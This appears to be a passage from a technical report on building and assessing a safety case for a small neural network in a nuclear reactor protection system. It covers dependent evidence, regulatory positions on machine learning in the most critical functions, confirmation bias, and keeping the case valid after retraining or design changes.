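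The developer can show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a residual risk, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). An accepted risk still has to fit within the 0.001. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning, assumptions and possible impact of every defeater, especially one that the developer dismisses, so that a reviewer can check the decision later.

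### Testing the weakest number

The share of demands outside the verified region is the most doubtful figure, because it depends on how well the simulator's mix of demands matches the plant's.

| Demands outside the region | Their contribution to the pfd | Left for errors in the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| 5% | 0.001 | Almost nothing |

If 5% of demands leave the region, no margin remains even if the reference model is nearly perfect. The simulator could plausibly give 0.5% when the true figure is 5%. Suppose 4.5% of the plant's real demands are pump failures at unusually low pressure, which always leave the region, and the simulator never produces them. Another 10,000 simulated demands would still put the share leaving the region at about 0.5%.

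Operating experience won't settle the question either. With one demand a year, ten years in which every demand stayed inside the region would show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 26% of demands fall outside it.

The developer has three practical options. The verifier may be able to extend the proof to cover pump failures at low pressure. The plant could avoid running in the states from which such demands start. Or the developer could show that the monitor and the formula each fail on only 0.1% of the demands they receive, which would reduce the contribution to 0.0001 again, even at 5%. This would take 2,995 tests of each instead of 299.

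### Why confidence from different methods doesn't add up

A proof, a set of tests and a monitor may all depend on the same simulator or the same experiments, so they may not be three separate reasons to trust the network.

| Evidence | Depends on the simulator | Depends on the bundle tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of agreement with the reference model | No | Yes, through the reference model |
| Network's accuracy on held-out bundle tests | No | Yes |
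| Count of demands outside the region | Yes | No |
| Tests of the monitor | Yes | No |
| Tests of the formula | Yes | Yes, if engineers fitted the formula to them |

Suppose a calibration error made every critical heat flux in the bundle tests 5% too high. When the true ratio is 1.2, the reference model gives 1.26, and the network may be another 0.04 higher, at 1.30, so the channel doesn't trip. The proof would still succeed, and the network would still do well on the held-out tests. The formula's output would also match the network's because both have the same error.

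Suppose three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If half of each check's misses come from one shared error in the data, all three miss the fault about one time in twenty, compared with one in a thousand if their misses were independent.

To judge what a piece of evidence adds, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well it discriminates between a claim and its opposite. One measure they describe is

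(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c))

where P(e|c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. Take a set of simulator tests that a sound network passes 95% of the time. A network that departs from the simulator might pass 5% of the time, which gives a measure of 0.9. But if the danger is an error in the simulator itself, a network that copied the error also passes 95% of the time, and the measure is 0. The same tests are therefore strong evidence against one fault and no evidence against the other. The remedy is evidence with a different origin, such as bundle measurements from a second laboratory that nobody used for fitting.

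Some researchers go further and calculate one confidence figure for a whole safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that these techniques would give trustworthy results in practice, because their proponents usually offer an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate such figures to give an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings of low, medium and high, although they find it useful to vary the numbers in a model of dependent evidence and see what changes. An assessor of the margin network can sensibly calculate with rates based on countable events, such as missed demands, but a figure such as "97% confidence in the safety case" would mean very little.

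### Trained models in the highest safety class

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a trained model belongs in a category A function at all.

The strictest view is that machine learning doesn't belong in the most critical systems, and the European space handbook takes this view for its own most critical software. ONR's 2021 study reports that some researchers reject any safety-critical decision that an AI product can't explain. It says regulators may judge, for this reason, that fully autonomous AI is too immature for the most safety-critical systems, but it doesn't recommend a ban. The IET advises a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe, which doesn't necessarily mean excluding AI.

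A ban on machine learning is easy to enforce and removes a class of poorly understood failures. But it treats a network with 121 trained parameters, for which a verifier can prove useful properties, the same as an image model with millions. A ban also does not guarantee rigour elsewhere. Adelard criticises an international standard for low-speed automated driving that excludes sensors based on machine learning but requires only about five tests.

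CNSC, ONR and NRC lean towards admitting a model when verified parts of the system support the safety claim, since in their 2024 paper they rely on the surrounding architecture for reliability that nobody can demonstrate in the AI component. Grosvenor and colleagues likewise keep validated physics as the safety basis for their microreactor controller. This approach depends on showing that the model can't interfere with the verified parts, which Eskins and Birla list as an open question. It also limits the benefit of using a network, because a formula good enough to support the safety claim may be able to replace it.

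The most permissive position is to accept a model based on strong statistical and formal evidence about the model itself. ONR's 2021 study comes closest to this position. It describes work on autonomous vehicles that first gathers evidence from development, such as formal proofs of a network's robustness, and then strengthens it with conservative Bayesian inference from successful operation. Vehicles accumulate operating experience far faster than a protection system with one demand a year. The study places a fully autonomous protection system at its highest level of "assurance challenge" and recommends starting with simpler, less critical uses. Bloomfield and Rushby designed their framework partly for systems whose major functions use machine learning, but they argue for better reasoning and don't endorse using a learned model to trip a reactor.

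On the evidence in the record, the margin network fits the middle position. The proof is strong, but errors in the reference model remain unresolved, and only the formula can guard against them. A small network could qualify on its own evidence if enough independent measurements bounded those errors. A camera model, whose demand profile nobody can specify, is much further from qualifying.

### The charge of confirmation bias

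In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called that case a "lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the loss. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argues more generally, in Hawkins's summary, that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The problem gets worse if they write the case after the design is finished, when there is pressure to approve it, or treat it as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

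One reply is that other methods of approval have the same weakness. Ladkin, in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes* (2014), asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft wouldn't suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to a similar thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that submitted the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias. These are personal observations, and even if right, they show only that safety cases may be no worse than the alternative.

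In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk of bias is credible but reject the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and consists largely of interviews and accounts of individual projects. Few other safety methods have better evidence, because their effects are hard to measure.

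Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges after each level of the argument before starting the next, with independent reviews along the way. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building a counter-case, an argument that the main claim is false. For the margin network, an independent team would try to show that the calculation fails on more than one demand in a thousand. The team would probably start with the simulator's mix of demands and the reference model, since an error in either could invalidate the claim without causing any test to fail. It should also check the status column, because an optimistic author could easily mark an assumed claim as "tested".

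### Keeping the case valid after a change

The record applies to one set of weights, one fuel design and one set of sensors, so if any of them changes, part of the evidence no longer applies.

| Change | Evidence lost | Evidence kept | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The proof, the region, the count of demands outside it, and tests of the network and monitor | Bundle tests, reference model and hardware tests | The proof, the count, the monitor's limits and tests, the formula's tests on the demands it would now receive, and the replay of plant records |
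| A different type of sensor | Assumptions about noise, delay and faults in the simulated signals | The proof of agreement | Integration and timing tests, and simulated demands with the new noise and delay |
| A new fuel design | Bundle tests, reference model, formula and training data | Verification of the program and hardware | New bundle tests, and then nearly everything else |
| Sensor drift | The claim that readings match plant conditions | The proof, and tests with accurate sensors | Calibration, and a review of estimates since the last good one |
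| Ageing or new operating practices | The mix of simulated demands and the count outside the region | The proof of agreement | A revised mix and a new count |

New fuel is the change most likely to mislead people, because the proof that the network agrees with the reference model remains mathematically valid even though the model describes the old fuel. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which testers had checked their reference for correct answers only against the previous version of a system. Even a small change in the requirements made that check worthless as evidence about the new version, because it did not cover the parts that had changed.

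ONR's 2021 study adds that a developer should consider retraining after someone fixes a bug in the training software, since the bug may have affected the installed weights. Rerunning the proof for the margin network might take only minutes. Counting the demands outside the region is also quick, because the developer can compare stored input histories with the new region without simulating them again. But the final count needs fresh demands, because repeated retraining can tune the network to the stored ones.

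Some models update themselves during operation. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes CNSC, ONR and NRC as saying there may be a benefit in retraining AI dynamically as new information arrives. In a protection system, this would conflict with the UK principle that only secured maintenance facilities, under strict administrative control, may alter the system's logic or data. ONR's 2021 study suggests the simplest solution is to prohibit such models. The plant can still retrain the network offline and install it as a maintenance task.

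US medical-device regulation offers a way to avoid a full review of every change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and how they are likely to affect benefit and risk. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Lamb reports that the NRC may draw on the experience of the FDA or the Federal Aviation Administration in its future work on AI guidance.

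A plan for the margin network might look like this:

- *Permitted change.* Retraining on additional bundle tests of the same fuel, with the same four inputs and 20 hidden units.
- *Acceptance tests.* A new proof of the 0.04 limit, at most 0.5% of fresh simulated demands outside the region at 95% confidence, and no unnecessary trips in 30 reactor-years of replayed records.
- *Installation.* One operating cycle in which the new network runs beside the old one without a vote, followed by one channel at a time.
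- *Full review.* Required for new fuel, a different type of sensor, a larger network or any failed acceptance test.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a harmful update to a diagnostic device can show up quickly in the results when a hospital uses the device on hundreds of patients a month. The protection system may go a year without a demand, and running the new network in parallel for a cycle would mainly show how it behaves in normal operation. The acceptance tests would therefore have to be strict enough to justify the change before anyone installs it.
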